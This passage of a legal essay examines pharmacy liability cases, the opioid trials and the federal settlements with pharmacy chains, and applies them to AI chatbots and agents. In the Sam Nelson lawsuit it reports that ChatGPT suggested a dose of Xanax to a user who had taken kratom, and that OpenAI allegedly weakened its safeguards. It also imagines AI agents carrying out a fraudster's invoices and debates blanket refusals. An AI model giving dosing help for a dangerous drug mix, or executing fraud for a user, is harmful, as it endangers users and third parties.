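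The Cottam jury put 51% of the fault on CVS and 49% on Cottam, who had delayed seeking help. Scally (2001) reported in *Proper Scope Of Duty To Warn Before Court* that the award was about $700,000, reduced to $357,000 for Cottam's share of the fault. The jury assigned no percentage to his psychiatrist or therapist, who had settled before the trial, so the figures are little evidence of how a jury would divide fault between a doctor and a pharmacy.

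The McLaughlins' case had not reached that stage. The Indiana court said that a jury could consider McLaughlin's responsibility, including what he knew about the drug and whether he acted deliberately. If his suicide attempt was voluntary, it might break the chain of causation and spare the pharmacy liability for the resulting harm, but the pharmacy could still be liable if addiction had driven him to it.

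Indiana law gives pharmacists a reason to refuse when in doubt, because a statute protects them from civil liability when they refuse a prescription in good faith for the patient's safety. Hall Render's *Indiana Pharmacists Not Subject to Private Lawsuits for Refusal to Fulfill Prescriptions* (2015) reports on patients who sued pharmacies for such refusals. The court held that the patients had no right to sue but could complain to the state's attorney general. A pharmacy can therefore owe damages for filling a bad prescription, but generally not for refusing a good one. The doctor brought a separate defamation claim over what the pharmacies had reportedly told patients, so pharmacists who refuse must still be careful about how they explain it.

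### Sam Nelson and ChatGPT

The Chicago essay applies these cases to AI chatbots and opens with the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced. Early on 31 May 2025, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken a large quantity of kratom, a plant-based drug, and asked whether Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug, would ease his nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous, then suggested a dose and offered further help. He died hours later with alcohol, kratom and Xanax in his system.

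His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 12 May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). They say that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drug use (Engadget, *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*), and they allege that OpenAI knowingly weakened the safeguards in a newer version (Daily Journal, *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*). If they can prove this, the case would resemble Happel, where someone bypassed an existing safeguard, except that OpenAI's decision would have affected every user at once.

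OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. According to Particle's *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen’s Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health*, the company responded that Nelson used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer public, and that clinicians helped design the current safeguards. This response is relevant to the parents' request for an order pausing ChatGPT Health, a newer service, but it does not settle whether the version Nelson used was defective.

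California has since grouped several lawsuits over the same model, GPT-4o, before one San Francisco court, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. In August 2026 the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No reported ruling has yet decided whether OpenAI owed Nelson a duty like a pharmacist's. The parents' main theory is product liability, which does not depend on the pharmacy cases.

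### The case for narrow refusals

The essay uses Happel to support a duty to warn based on information the system already has, Hooks to support a duty to notice a worsening pattern, and Cottam to support a duty to give complete information once the system has started to advise. It also takes from Riff the idea that anyone who gives a person individual advice about a drug becomes responsible for that advice.

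Under this approach, ChatGPT should have refused to suggest a dose but still explained why the combination could stop Nelson's breathing, warned him that his nausea might be a sign of danger, and directed him to medical help and Poison Control. The essay opposes blanket refusals because people who get no answer from a chatbot will ask friends or internet forums. Etkin and Joralemon agree in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, where they call a blanket refusal "an abdication". They would let a chatbot explain how to test a drug for fentanyl, a very strong opioid, but not how to make methamphetamine.

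This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Studies of syringe exchanges and overdose medicines suggest that practical help can reduce deaths without increasing drug use. The essay acknowledges that no published study has measured how often leading chatbots refuse drug questions, where people go afterwards, or which kind of response leads to better outcomes. Nelson's case doesn't show which of the two policies is better either, because ChatGPT would have withheld the dose under both. The policies differ in what it would have told him next.

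The pharmacy cases also fit the essay's argument less well than it suggests. In Cottam, CVS was liable because it had given the patient a seemingly complete list of side effects, while a pharmacy that gave no list would usually have had no duty to warn. CVS's lawyer warned the court that pharmacies might stop giving warnings for this reason. An AI company that followed Cottam might well choose the blanket refusals that the essay opposes.

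The pharmacists in Hooks could see the pattern because their computer kept McLaughlin's history, but the essay recommends that chatbots retain as little as possible, since people may not ask for help if they fear a permanent record. It proposes looking for patterns within existing conversations, without tracking users indefinitely. That would work for someone whose questions become more alarming over one evening. It would probably miss a change spread over many separate chats, and Nelson had been talking to ChatGPT for 18 months.

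A chatbot also usually has no doctor to call. The pharmacists in Riff, Happel and Hooks could have raised the problem with the person who wrote the prescription, but ChatGPT could only urge Nelson to contact someone himself.

### When someone else would be hurt

In all four pharmacy cases, the injured person was the customer whose prescription the pharmacy filled. A warning can work well in such cases because the customer wants to avoid the injury. Happel presumably would not have taken the Toradol if the pharmacist had warned her. But an AI agent that warns a chief executive that deleting messages will endanger an employee does nothing to protect the employee, particularly if the chief executive already knows of the danger.

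The argument that people will go ahead anyway is also weaker when the harm falls on someone else. A person determined to take a drug can often do so without a chatbot's help. But the Max Planck experiments with die rolls found that many people who would let a machine cheat for them would not do the cheating themselves. Refusing their request may therefore prevent the harm altogether.

Courts have been cautious about holding medical professionals responsible to people other than their patients. In explaining Hooks, the Indiana court cited its earlier finding that a doctor who prescribed steroids could not reasonably foresee that the patient would use a weapon against someone else. The Illinois court begins its account of the learned intermediary doctrine with a case in which a psychiatric patient crashed a car after taking prescribed drugs and drinking alcohol. The passenger's claims against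 the hospital and the drug manufacturers failed.

Massachusetts goes further, and the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Coombes v. Florio and the Implications of a Sudden Expansion* explains that a doctor there who fails to warn a patient about a drug's side effects may be liable to a third person the patient injures. The court accepted this duty partly because it required only the warning the doctor already owed the patient, and the doctor still did not have to refuse the patient anything.

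These cases therefore give good support to a duty for an AI agent to warn its user, but much less to a duty to refuse a principal in order to protect an outsider. A clear warning may be enough when the only person at risk is an adult user who understands the danger, but the agent has to stop if the user wants it to hurt someone else.

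## The opioid trials brought by counties, a city and a state

Heidi Happel and Patricia Riff could each name the prescription, the doctor and the pharmacy behind their injuries. A county usually can't trace its overdose cases that way. Many overdose patients started on prescribed pills, which may have come from a friend rather than a pharmacy, and moved on to heroin or fentanyl. So counties, cities and states sued drug makers, wholesale distributors and pharmacy chains over the opioid epidemic as a whole. Most of the companies settled, but a few cases went to trial, and the courts had to decide how responsible businesses were for the harm if they had only filled other people's orders.

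### Why governments chose public nuisance

The governments relied heavily on public nuisance, an old claim for conduct that harms a whole community, such as blocking a road or fouling a river. Ohio defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public", according to the Sixth Circuit's order in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (Griffin, 2023).

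This claim appeals to counties partly because they need to show only that a harmful condition exists in the community and that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in producing it. They do not have to show which pharmacist harmed which resident. A jury cut Robert Cottam's award for his own carelessness, but it does not cut a county's award for the carelessness of residents, because they are not the ones suing. The usual remedy is abatement, which means ending the harmful condition. For opioids, that involves paying for future addiction treatment and prevention, whereas damages compensate people for injuries they have already suffered.

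Product liability law fitted the facts badly because nothing was wrong with the pills. The counties complained that pharmacies had let too many pills reach the wrong people.

### A third of the bill for three chains

Lake and Trumbull counties, near Cleveland, sued CVS, Walgreens and Walmart for filling opioid prescriptions without controls to stop the illicit ones. Dan Polster, a federal judge handling opioid lawsuits from across the country, made this a test case. The counties claimed an "absolute" public nuisance, which in Ohio requires intentional conduct or an abnormally dangerous condition, so proving that the chains were careless would not have been enough.

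In November 2021 the jury found that an oversupply of legal opioids, and their diversion into the illicit market, was a public nuisance in both counties. It also found that the chains had "engaged in intentional and/or illegal conduct" that was a substantial factor in producing the nuisance. This wording does not show whether the jurors thought the chains had meant to cause the oversupply or had only broken the drug laws.

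Polster decided the remedy himself in August 2022. He wrote that no federal judge had ever had to work out the scope and cost of such a remedy, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge orders 3 pharmacy chains to pay over $650M*. As BenefitsPRO (2022) reported, he also found that neither side had proposed a plan he could adopt in full, and that the chains had failed to offer a reasonable one.

The counties' lawyers put the total damage at $3.3 billion, according to Gillispie, who covered the ruling for the Associated Press. Polster reduced that figure using evidence from one of the chains' experts. He then ordered the three chains to pay a third of the reduced total, because manufacturers and distributors had also contributed to the crisis. Their share was about $650 million, which implies a total of roughly $1.95 billion. Lake County was to get $306 million and Trumbull County $344 million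 over 15 years, with nearly $87 million due immediately.

Manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies would each owe a third if they split the cost equally. If that was the reasoning, the doctors who wrote the prescriptions bore no share. An equal split is a simple but rough guess about who did what. A manufacturer that misled doctors about addiction did something quite different from a pharmacy that failed to check on those doctors, and nothing suggests that the two contributed equally.

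The order also made the chains jointly and severally liable, according to *CVS, Walgreens and Walmart to Pay $650.5M in National Opioid Epidemic Case*, by the counties' lawyers at Simmons Hanly Conroy. A judge can do this while giving the chains only a third of the cost, by dividing the cost between groups and then making each member of a group liable for the group's whole share. If Walmart had been unable to pay, CVS and Walgreens would have had to cover its part of the $650 million. They would not have had to cover the manufacturers' third, so the counties carried the risk that it would go unpaid. One manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, had gone bankrupt.

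Retailers thought even this was unfair. Retail Litigation Center's *Trumbull County, OH v. Purdue Pharma L.P. et al* (2022) summarises a brief arguing that courts should divide such costs by each company's contribution when they have a reasonable basis for doing so, such as market share or sales volume. Volume is easy to measure, but it doesn't reflect how careful each company was. Suppose one pharmacy fills 80,000 opioid prescriptions, of which 1% are improper, and another fills 20,000, of which 10% are improper. If the court divided the cost by volume, the first pharmacy would pay 80%, although it filled only about 29% of the improper prescriptions (800 of 2,800). Dividing the cost by improper prescriptions would be fairer, but someone would have to work out which ones were improper.

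### How the Ohio award lost its legal basis

The chains appealed on several grounds, including how Polster had divided the cost. The Sixth Circuit considered only whether Ohio law allowed the claim, because if it didn't, the other grounds wouldn't matter.

Ohio's product liability statute replaces the older judge-made claims over harmful products. In 2007 the legislature added that a product liability claim includes "any public nuisance claim" about the supply, marketing or sale of a product. Polster thought the counties' claim survived because he read the statute as covering only claims for compensation, whereas the counties wanted money to fix a continuing problem. He also thought the case was about how the chains had dispensed the drugs, including their failure to detect red flags, rather than about the drugs as products. A magistrate judge had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about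 a nearly identical claim from another county.

The Sixth Circuit referred the question to the Ohio Supreme Court, which sided with the chains in December 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the justices were largely unanimous and that a lawyer for the counties called the decision "devastating". The ruling removed the legal basis for the whole award, which depended on the nuisance claim.

The Ohio Supreme Court was interpreting a statute. It did not decide that the jury had been wrong about what the chains did, and a similar claim could still succeed in a state without such a law. If a court treats an AI agent as a product, a statute like Ohio's might block a public nuisance claim over how a company supplied it, and a city or county would then have to sue on other grounds.

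### San Francisco and Walgreens

Federal judge Charles Breyer heard San Francisco's case against Walgreens in a full trial without a jury. In August 2022 he held that the company had substantially contributed to a public nuisance in the city by not adequately checking opioid prescriptions with red flags before filling them. Because the ruling concerned the company's own conduct, Walgreens could not answer it just by blaming the doctors who wrote the prescriptions.

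Breyer left the amount for a later stage, and the parties settled before he reached it. Retail TouchPoints' *Albertsons Settles National Opioid Claims for $774 Million* reports that they agreed on $230 million in May 2023. The settlement is weak evidence of how much of the harm Walgreens should have paid for, because a company that settles is also paying to avoid the risk of a larger award. San Francisco kept its money, but the Ohio counties, which had won nearly three times as much at trial, did not keep theirs because the ruling behind the award was later overturned.

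### Washington State against Albertsons

The Washington State Attorney General originally sued three chains, Albertsons, Kroger and Rite Aid, for public nuisance and breaches of consumer protection law. Kroger settled in 2024 for $47.5 million. Albertsons, which owns Safeway, went to trial in Seattle on 13 July 2026 before Judge Janet Helson, without a jury.

*Albertsons Had Duty To Curb Opioid Diversion, Judge Rules* (Adlin, 2026) reports that Helson had already held, on 1 June, that both Albertsons and Safeway had legal duties to prevent diversion. According to Courthouse News' *Albertsons opioid crisis trial kicks off in Washington*, the trial was to decide whether the company had acted reasonably and whether its conduct had played a substantial role in the crisis.

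The state alleged that Albertsons dispensed more than 641 million opioid pills in Washington between 2006 and 2022. It said that about 60% of the orders, or more than 6.5 million prescriptions, had red flags, and that for almost all of these there was little or no sign that the company had checked them. One customer allegedly bought 1,440 methadone pills on a single day in 2009. The state's lawyers also said that one family doctor accounted for 60% of the oxycodone at one store, yet the company did not warn its pharmacists about him (Goldstein-Street, 2026, *Trial begins in WA suit against Albertsons over opioid epidemic liability*).

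Many of the allegations concerned the company's management. Albertsons had set up a compliance team after Safeway paid $3 million in 2017 over its failure to report stolen pills promptly. The state argued that the team was so busy reporting thefts and losses that it gave pharmacists little help with suspicious prescriptions. Law360's *Albertsons Pharmacy Work Was 'House Of Cards,' Judge Told* covers testimony Helson heard that pharmacists repeatedly told their supervisors that heavy workloads and thin staffing made it hard to review prescriptions. The state also said that the company sometimes did not let pharmacists refuse prescriptions from "pill mill" prescribers.

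The 6.5 million flagged prescriptions, spread over 17 years and about 200 pharmacies, come to roughly five per pharmacy per day. A pharmacy with enough staff could probably have checked that many. The figure is weaker as evidence of harm, because if 60% of all opioid prescriptions have a red flag, many of the flagged ones must have been for patients in real pain. A missing record also does not prove that nobody checked.

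Albertsons disputed the figure on similar grounds. Its lawyer, Enu Mainigi, said that the state's red-flag analysis had "never been used outside the courtroom", and that real guidance depended much more on context. She said the company had always told pharmacists to be cautious with unfamiliar prescribers, and that they could refuse a prescription if they could not resolve a concern. She conceded isolated mistakes but argued that they were too few to have contributed substantially to the epidemic. An expert for the company testified that its policies "met or exceeded" the standard of care, according to Law360's *Albertsons Witness Says Co.'s Opioid Policies Beat Standards*.

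By August, Helson seemed more impressed by the evidence of poor monitoring than by the evidence that it had caused the crisis. Law360's *'So What?': Albertsons Judge Skeptical Of Wash. Opioid Suit* reports that she told the state's lawyers she was still sceptical about causation, but she let the trial continue. Law360's *Albertsons Judge Hears Testimony On Rx Opioid, Abuse Link* reports that one of the state's experts had described an "undeniable" causal link between excess prescription opioids and later problems with heroin and fentanyl. Even if that is right, it only connects the overall supply of pills to the epidemic. The state also had to connect the epidemic to the particular pills that Albertsons should have held back.

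On 5 November 2026, Helson ordered Albertsons to pay $900 million. She ruled that the company had contributed to the addiction crisis by failing to prevent opioid misuse, according to KIRO 7's *Albertson’s faces $900 million penalty for failing to stop opioid misuse* (2026). Albertsons therefore also lost on causation, which Helson had doubted in August.

The attorney general's office, which won the case, says it proved that most of the 641 million pills had red flags that Albertsons did not properly investigate, KIRO 7 reports. The company said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal, according to OPB's *Albertsons must pay $900M for role in Washington opioid crisis, judge rules* (2026).

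The amount is small compared with the estimated cost of the crisis. An expert told the court that addressing the harm from prescription opioids in Washington would cost nearly $44.4 billion, according to Law360's *Albertsons Judge Hears $44B Opioid Abatement Plan In Wash*. The state asked for about 5% of that sum, according to Law360's *Albertsons Owes $2.2B For Opioids, Wash. Says As Trial Ends*. The award was about 2%. In Ohio, three chains had to pay a third of a much smaller total.

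In April 2026 Albertsons agreed in principle to pay up to $773.8 million to other state and local governments, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $773 Million Agreement in Principle with Albertsons* (2026). Washington refused to join the agreement and won more on its own, although it could still lose the award on appeal.

### "Doctors hold the only key"

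Mainigi told the court that "doctors hold the only key" and that no sale can happen without a prescription. Every sale does need a prescription, but it also needs a pharmacist to fill it. If needing someone else's help were a defence, a corrupt doctor could use it too, since the doctor's patients could not have got the pills without a pharmacy.

The defence is stronger when the doctors were honest. From the 1990s, official guidance encouraged doctors to treat pain more aggressively, and many prescribed opioids in good faith. Mainigi pointed out that in 2005 Washington's own attorney general had joined other states' attorneys general in criticising the DEA for hindering access to the drugs. State rules from around that time also required pharmacies to deliver lawfully prescribed drugs, except in cases of fraud or error. Even a careful pharmacist would have filled these prescriptions, and some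 of the patients would have become addicted. It is hard to see why a pharmacy should pay for that part of the harm.

This reasoning has succeeded in court. An Orange County judge in a California case against drug makers found "simply no evidence" that the rise in prescriptions was anything other than appropriate treatment for patients in need, according to Courthouse News. Distributors also won at trial in West Virginia, although a federal appeals court overturned that verdict in 2025. The Ohio jury and the judges in San Francisco and Washington did not accept that the doctors' role cleared the pharmacies. In all three cases, the governments had evidence of the chains' own failures to check, so they did not have to show that the chains were to blame for everything the doctors prescribed.

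A pharmacy is therefore responsible for, at most, the harm that proper checks would have prevented. Even this is hard to work out. Suppose a pharmacy fills 100 flagged prescriptions without checking them, and proper checks would have cleared 70 and stopped 30. If 20 of those 30 customers would have got the same pills from a careless pharmacy down the road, the first pharmacy seems to have made a difference in only 10 cases.

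But the pharmacy down the road can make the same excuse about its own customers. If a court accepts both excuses, neither pharmacy is responsible for the customers who could have gone to either one. This is a good reason to ask whether each pharmacy was a substantial factor in the harm, without requiring proof that its refusal alone would have kept the pills off the street. It also supports setting one combined share for all the pharmacies, as Polster did for the three chains, since together they could have stopped these customers.

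Dividing the cost purely by blame, however, can give a pharmacy a financial reason not to check prescriptions. A doctor who sells prescriptions for cash is far more blameworthy than a pharmacist who fails to ask questions, so a jury might put 95% of a $1,000 loss on the doctor and 5% on the pharmacy. If the pharmacy owed only its own $50 and a proper check cost $60 in staff time, it would save money by never checking. Its share would be lowest when the doctor was most corrupt, which is when the check matters most. Joint and several liability removes this incentive, because the pharmacy may have to pay the full $1,000 if the doctor has disappeared or gone bankrupt. However, the pharmacy may then pay much more than its share of the blame.

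The fairest way to start setting the share of responsibility for a party that could have stopped the harm is probably to estimate how much of the harm would have been prevented if everyone in its position had carried out checks. The Ohio order's structure came closest to this, but the court did not base its one-third figure on such an estimate.

### When many AI agents contribute to one harm

Suppose a fraudster uses AI agents from five deployers to send false invoices to thousands of small firms. Each firm loses a few hundred dollars, too little to justify a lawsuit. Each deployer can say that the fraudster gave the orders and would have used another company's agent if its own had refused. As with the two pharmacies, if a court accepted this argument from all five, only the fraudster would be responsible. The court could instead assign the deployers a joint share of the responsibility if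 reasonable checks by all of them would have stopped the fraud.

The opioid trials also support one option Gabison and Xian describe, suing a deployer for its own carelessness. The governments sued the chains over their monitoring and policies, and did not have to identify a negligent pharmacist first. A government could likewise sue a deployer that gave its AI agent poor rules or ignored signs that the agent was carrying out fraudulent orders.

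Public nuisance may still be the wrong claim for the invoices. Causing thousands of firms to lose money separately does not obviously interfere with a right that the public holds in common, and a court might leave each firm to bring its own small case. Governments might have a stronger claim if AI agents disrupted something everyone uses, such as an emergency phone line.

Deployers would also find it harder than Albertsons to blame a shortage of staff. A pharmacist who is behind on the day's prescriptions may not write down why a suspicious one was all right, and years later nobody can tell whether anyone checked it. An AI agent can record what it checked with almost no extra work. If a deployer has no such records for thousands of suspicious orders, a court could reasonably suspect that it chose not to keep them.

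## The federal cases against Walgreens, Walmart and CVS

The Justice Department sued Walmart in December 2020, CVS in December 2024 and Walgreens in January 2025, accusing all three chains of knowingly filling invalid prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. Each company settled before trial. The government put much of the blame on headquarters, where managers allegedly had warnings about corrupt doctors that pharmacists never saw and set targets that left pharmacists little time to check prescriptions.

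Most of what follows comes from two U.S. Department of Justice filings, the *Complaint* (2020) against Walmart and the *Consolidated Complaint in Intervention* (2024) against CVS. No court tested these claims at trial, and government lawyers chose which emails to quote. But many of the allegations rest on the companies' own records, such as counts of the prescriptions that pharmacists filled after a warning.

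### What headquarters knew about doctors

In 2009 the DEA tried to revoke a Walmart pharmacy's registration, and in a 2011 agreement the company agreed to tell the agency whenever a pharmacist refused to fill a prescription because it was invalid. Pharmacists described each refusal on a form, and a compliance team at headquarters copied the forms into a spreadsheet. The team sent the DEA some of this information but removed the pharmacists' comments, so the agency generally did not see why they had refused.

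For years the team did not warn other Walmart pharmacists either. In May 2014 a regional manager pointed out that customers turned away at one store would go to another, and asked whether Walmart could flag doctors under investigation. A senior compliance manager replied that there was "no communication we can put out". Yet Walmart's software already alerted pharmacists when a doctor's licence had expired, so it could probably have alerted them to suspect doctors too. Another compliance manager had explained in 2013 that the forms were for defending pharmacists if a doctor or patient complained about a refusal. Pharmacists could not search one another's refusals until 2015, and even then many did not know they could.

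In March 2015 a Walmart pharmacist in Colorado Springs refused to fill a nurse practitioner's prescription for oxycodone because the nurse practitioner's office gave only vague answers about the patient's treatment. Three days later a Walmart in nearby Falcon gave the same patient 360 oxycodone tablets on a prescription from the same nurse practitioner.

CVS's headquarters ranked doctors by how much they prescribed and interviewed some of those who stood out, but its pharmacists could not see the results. They also could not leave notes about a doctor for colleagues at other branches. The government alleged that CVS left out a note-sharing feature so that pharmacists would not use it "to justify automatically refusing a prescription".

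Howard Diamond ran pain clinics in Texas. Between 2014 and July 2017, CVS staff referred him to the company's compliance team 13 times. In one referral, staff reported that he had written six prescriptions for a patient who was already dead. The branch that discovered this later filled another 156 of his prescriptions. In June 2017 the compliance team recommended blocking him, but a company medical director decided that pharmacists should keep filling his prescriptions. CVS did not stop until weeks after a grand jury indicted him. He pleaded guilty in 2018 and received a 20-year prison sentence.

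These pharmacists escalated repeatedly and it achieved very little, because the people they escalated to either did nothing or overruled the advice to stop.

### Refusing everything from one doctor

A pharmacist at either chain could refuse a single prescription. Walmart's written policy banned "blanket refusals" of everything from a particular doctor, so its pharmacists had to assess each prescription separately and complete a form for every one they refused.

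In February 2015 the manager of a Walmart pharmacy in Texas asked headquarters for help with a doctor the complaint calls H.D. He appears to be Diamond, since the initials, the state and the 20-year sentence all match. She wrote that if her colleagues completed a form for each of his prescriptions, "that is all we would do all day long". Other chains had stopped accepting his prescriptions, which sent more of his patients to Walmart. The compliance team still would not let pharmacists refuse all of his prescriptions, and Walmart filled about 14,700 of his prescriptions for controlled drugs between February 2014 and March 2017.

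CVS told its branches not to keep their own lists of blocked doctors. When it bought Target's pharmacies, it also dropped the blocks they had placed on certain doctors, including Diamond.

The argument for judging prescriptions one at a time is reasonable. Even a corrupt doctor may have some patients in real pain, and in Holiday CVS the DEA itself had to point to particular prescriptions. A Walmart compliance manager told pharmacists that a DEA investigation was "simply a red flag to consider" and not a reason to stop filling legitimate prescriptions.

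Pharmacists had little chance of identifying H.D.'s legitimate prescriptions because H.D. would not answer their questions. They should have refused any prescription whose red flags they could not resolve, but the forms made refusing a prescription slower than filling it. Walmart also told pharmacists that state pharmacy boards prohibited blanket refusals, although its compliance team's tasks for 2014 included finding out whether pharmacists could make them. Walmart later allowed blanket refusals and began blocking some doctors' prescriptions at every store.

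### How staffing, speed and bonuses worked against checking

Walmart's managers set pharmacists a target of 20 minutes per prescription and later cut it to 15. They described the work as "a battle of seconds", ranked stores by the number of prescriptions filled, and used that number to help decide bonuses. The share of surveyed pharmacy employees who said they had enough staff for the workload fell from 59% in June 2012 to 43% by October 2014.

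At CVS, a prescription that a customer wanted within 15 minutes turned yellow on the screen as the deadline approached and red once it had passed. The company judged staff partly on how well they avoided red alerts and on customer surveys that asked about waiting times. Bonuses also depended on prescription volume. After 2012 CVS left controlled drugs out of the volume figures, which removed the direct reward for filling opioid prescriptions. But time spent checking an opioid prescription still left a pharmacist with less time to fill the prescriptions that counted toward the bonus.

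The staffing budgets had a similar flaw. To estimate how long each task should take, CVS timed a group of pharmacists who were meeting its targets, without finding out whether they also made the checks the law required. If they were skipping checks, every branch's budget left out the time those checks take. Branches that fell behind could lose staff hours, which put them further behind.

Employees sent hundreds of complaints about understaffing to CVS's ethics line. Managers reviewed the complaints the government quotes and concluded each time that the branch had as many staff hours as comparable branches. This comparison could not have revealed a chain-wide shortage.

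CVS did test better procedures. In 2018 it tried a checklist that pharmacists had to complete before dispensing certain high-risk opioids, but dropped it after estimating it would add $11 million in labour costs. In 2019 it introduced software that required pharmacists to call the doctor about very high doses and some dangerous combinations of drugs. The number of alerts overwhelmed the pharmacies, and CVS made the call optional. CVS then found in its own analysis that pharmacists skipped the call more than 80% of the time.

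That figure is strong evidence that the working conditions mattered, because these pharmacists had the warning on their screens. Some of the skipped calls may have been unnecessary, for example when a pharmacist already knew why a cancer patient needed a high dose. Requiring calls did not guarantee them, since a CVS district manager admitted that pharmacists sometimes recorded calls to doctors that they had never made.

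The government made similar allegations against Walgreens. It claimed that the company's leaders pressed pharmacists to dispense controlled drugs quickly (Insurance Journal, *Walgreens Ignored Red Flags in Dispensing Opioids, US Says*, 2025).

### Whether Walmart knew what its compliance team knew

The penalties apply to anyone who "knowingly" fills an invalid prescription. In one of its four claims against Walmart, the government alleged that the company's compliance team knew certain prescriptions were invalid but the pharmacists who filled them did not. Walmart argued that a company acts knowingly only if the same employee has the knowledge and does the act. A coalition of business groups filed a brief supporting Walmart. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), which joined the brief, objected to billions of dollars in liability based on "collective" knowledge.

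In the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Chief Judge Colm Connolly rejected Walmart's argument. He relied on a 1918 appeals court decision about a trust company that looked after land securing a loan, which neither side had cited. The company had to release parts of the land when the borrower asked, unless it knew the borrower had missed interest payments. A teller in its banking department knew about missed payments, but the trust department officers who released some of the land did not. The appeals court held that the company had known, because it "cannot thus divide itself into units or parts".

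Connolly likewise held that what the compliance team knew counted as Walmart's knowledge, even if the pharmacist who filled the prescription did not know it. Walmart argued that the decision to fill belonged to its pharmacists. Connolly answered that the compliance team's job was to gather and distribute the information Walmart needed to comply with the law.

The best practical reason for this rule comes from another case the government had cited, in which a federal appeals court warned that without it, companies could set up separate offices that signed certificates for government contracts and knew nothing about the facts. Under Walmart's rule, a pharmacy chain would be safest if it told its pharmacists as little as possible.

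Connolly combined one employee's knowledge with another's act, which is narrower than the phrase "collective knowledge" suggests. He did not have to decide whether a company knows something when two employees each hold half of the evidence and nobody has put it together. The 1918 court also refused to find bad faith or gross negligence, because the officers who released the land did not know about the missed payments. So combining what different employees knew and did can establish that a company acted knowingly, but it may not be enough where a law requires recklessness or intent.

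Walmart also argued that nobody on the compliance team knew of any specific invalid prescription. Knowing that a doctor is corrupt is different from knowing that a particular prescription is invalid. But Connolly thought the government had alleged enough to suggest knowledge or wilful blindness, so the case could continue, because it named doctors who the team allegedly knew were continually sending Walmart invalid prescriptions. The government would still have had to prove knowledge or wilful blindness at trial.

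Connolly dismissed two other claims because the law set no penalty for what the government described. One accused pharmacists of departing from proper pharmacy practice by failing to resolve red flags and record how. He found that the penalty applied to dispensing a drug without a prescription. A pharmacist who resolves a red flag and fills a valid prescription has not done that, even if they forget to record the reason.

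The other claim concerned Walmart's role as a wholesaler to its own stores. Walmart shipped about 37.5 million orders of controlled drugs over roughly four years and reported 204 of them to the DEA as suspicious. Its back-up supplier, which shipped far fewer orders, reported more than 13,000. This difference did not affect the outcome, because the penalty covered only reports required by the statute itself, and at the time only a regulation required these reports. Congress closed this gap in 2018, too late to cover these shipments.

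### The three settlements

Walgreens settled in April 2025 for $300 million, and it owes another $50 million if it is sold or merged before its 2032 financial year. The government based the amount on what the company could afford, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Walgreens agrees to pay at least $300 million in opioid settlement*. Walgreens said it strongly disagreed with the government's legal theory and admitted no liability. It also agreed to drop its own lawsuit in Texas over the issue, as CBS News' *Walgreens to pay $300 million to settle claims* reports.

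Walgreens signed a seven-year compliance agreement with the DEA and a five-year agreement with the federal health department's inspector general. Fierce Healthcare's *Walgreens will pay up to $350M in settlement with DOJ* reports that the second requires written policies, training, board oversight and regular reports.

Walmart settled on 28 August 2026 for $50 million, with no finding of liability. According to the DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions*, the company must set up a hotline where employees and patients can report suspected illegal dispensing, monitor its pharmacies' dispensing patterns, and create a process for evaluating suspect prescribers. These terms address some of the government's main complaints, but the announcement does not mention any duty to show pharmacists what the company learns about a prescriber.

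CVS settled on 13 October 2026 for $315 million and agreed to adopt further safeguards, which officials described only in general terms. ABC News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle case over opioid prescriptions* (2026) reports that the company strongly disagreed with the claims and admitted no wrongdoing. In 2024, CVS complained that the government was holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice". LeBlanc's *DOJ files complaint against CVS for filling 'unlawful' prescriptions of opioids* (2024) reports that the company also pointed out that the drugs were approved and that the government itself had licensed their prescribers.

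The complaint about vague standards is weak in the case of Diamond, whom CVS's own compliance team wanted to block. CVS also set its own standard in its 2015 training, which listed red flags and told pharmacists to refuse any prescription whose red flags they could not resolve. A pharmacist at one of the two Sanford branches made the same point about licences to investigators in 2011. In 2015, CVS paid $22 million over those branches and acknowledged that the company itself had a corresponding responsibility.

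The settlement amounts are a poor guide to how badly each chain behaved. Walgreens' amount depended on its finances. Walmart paid about a sixth of what CVS did, but the government had also sued CVS and Walgreens under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages for improper bills to public health programmes. The case against Walmart relied on drug law alone, and Connolly had already dismissed half of the claims. Walmart also settled six months after the Fifth Circuit ruled in the Neumann case. That ruling did not bind the Delaware court, but it gave pharmacies a new argument.

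All three sums are far below the possible penalties. CBS News reports that Walgreens could have been fined up to $80,850 for each improper prescription, or about $81 billion for a million of them. But CVS's $315 million is more than 28 times the estimated cost of the checklist it rejected. CVS would probably have saved money by adopting the checklist, although it might have lost some sales and the checklist would not have prevented everything the government complained about.

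### Omnicare and the pharmacists who sued

Omnicare, a CVS subsidiary, supplies drugs to residents of long-term care homes. In 2015 Uri Bassan, the pharmacist in charge of an Omnicare site in Albuquerque, New Mexico, sued the company on the government's behalf, alleging that it was billing public health programmes for drugs it had dispensed without valid prescriptions. The Justice Department later joined the case, and a court entered a judgment of nearly $949 million against Omnicare.

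Omnicare went into bankruptcy and in July 2026 reached a proposed $440 million settlement. According to the National Law Review's *Omnicare LLC & CVS Reach $440M FCA Settlement* (2026), Bassan is entitled to 15% to 25% of what the government recovers, which would be $66 million to $110 million. The settlement needed the bankruptcy court's approval, and the court scheduled a hearing for 12 August. CVS said it was not admitting wrongdoing.

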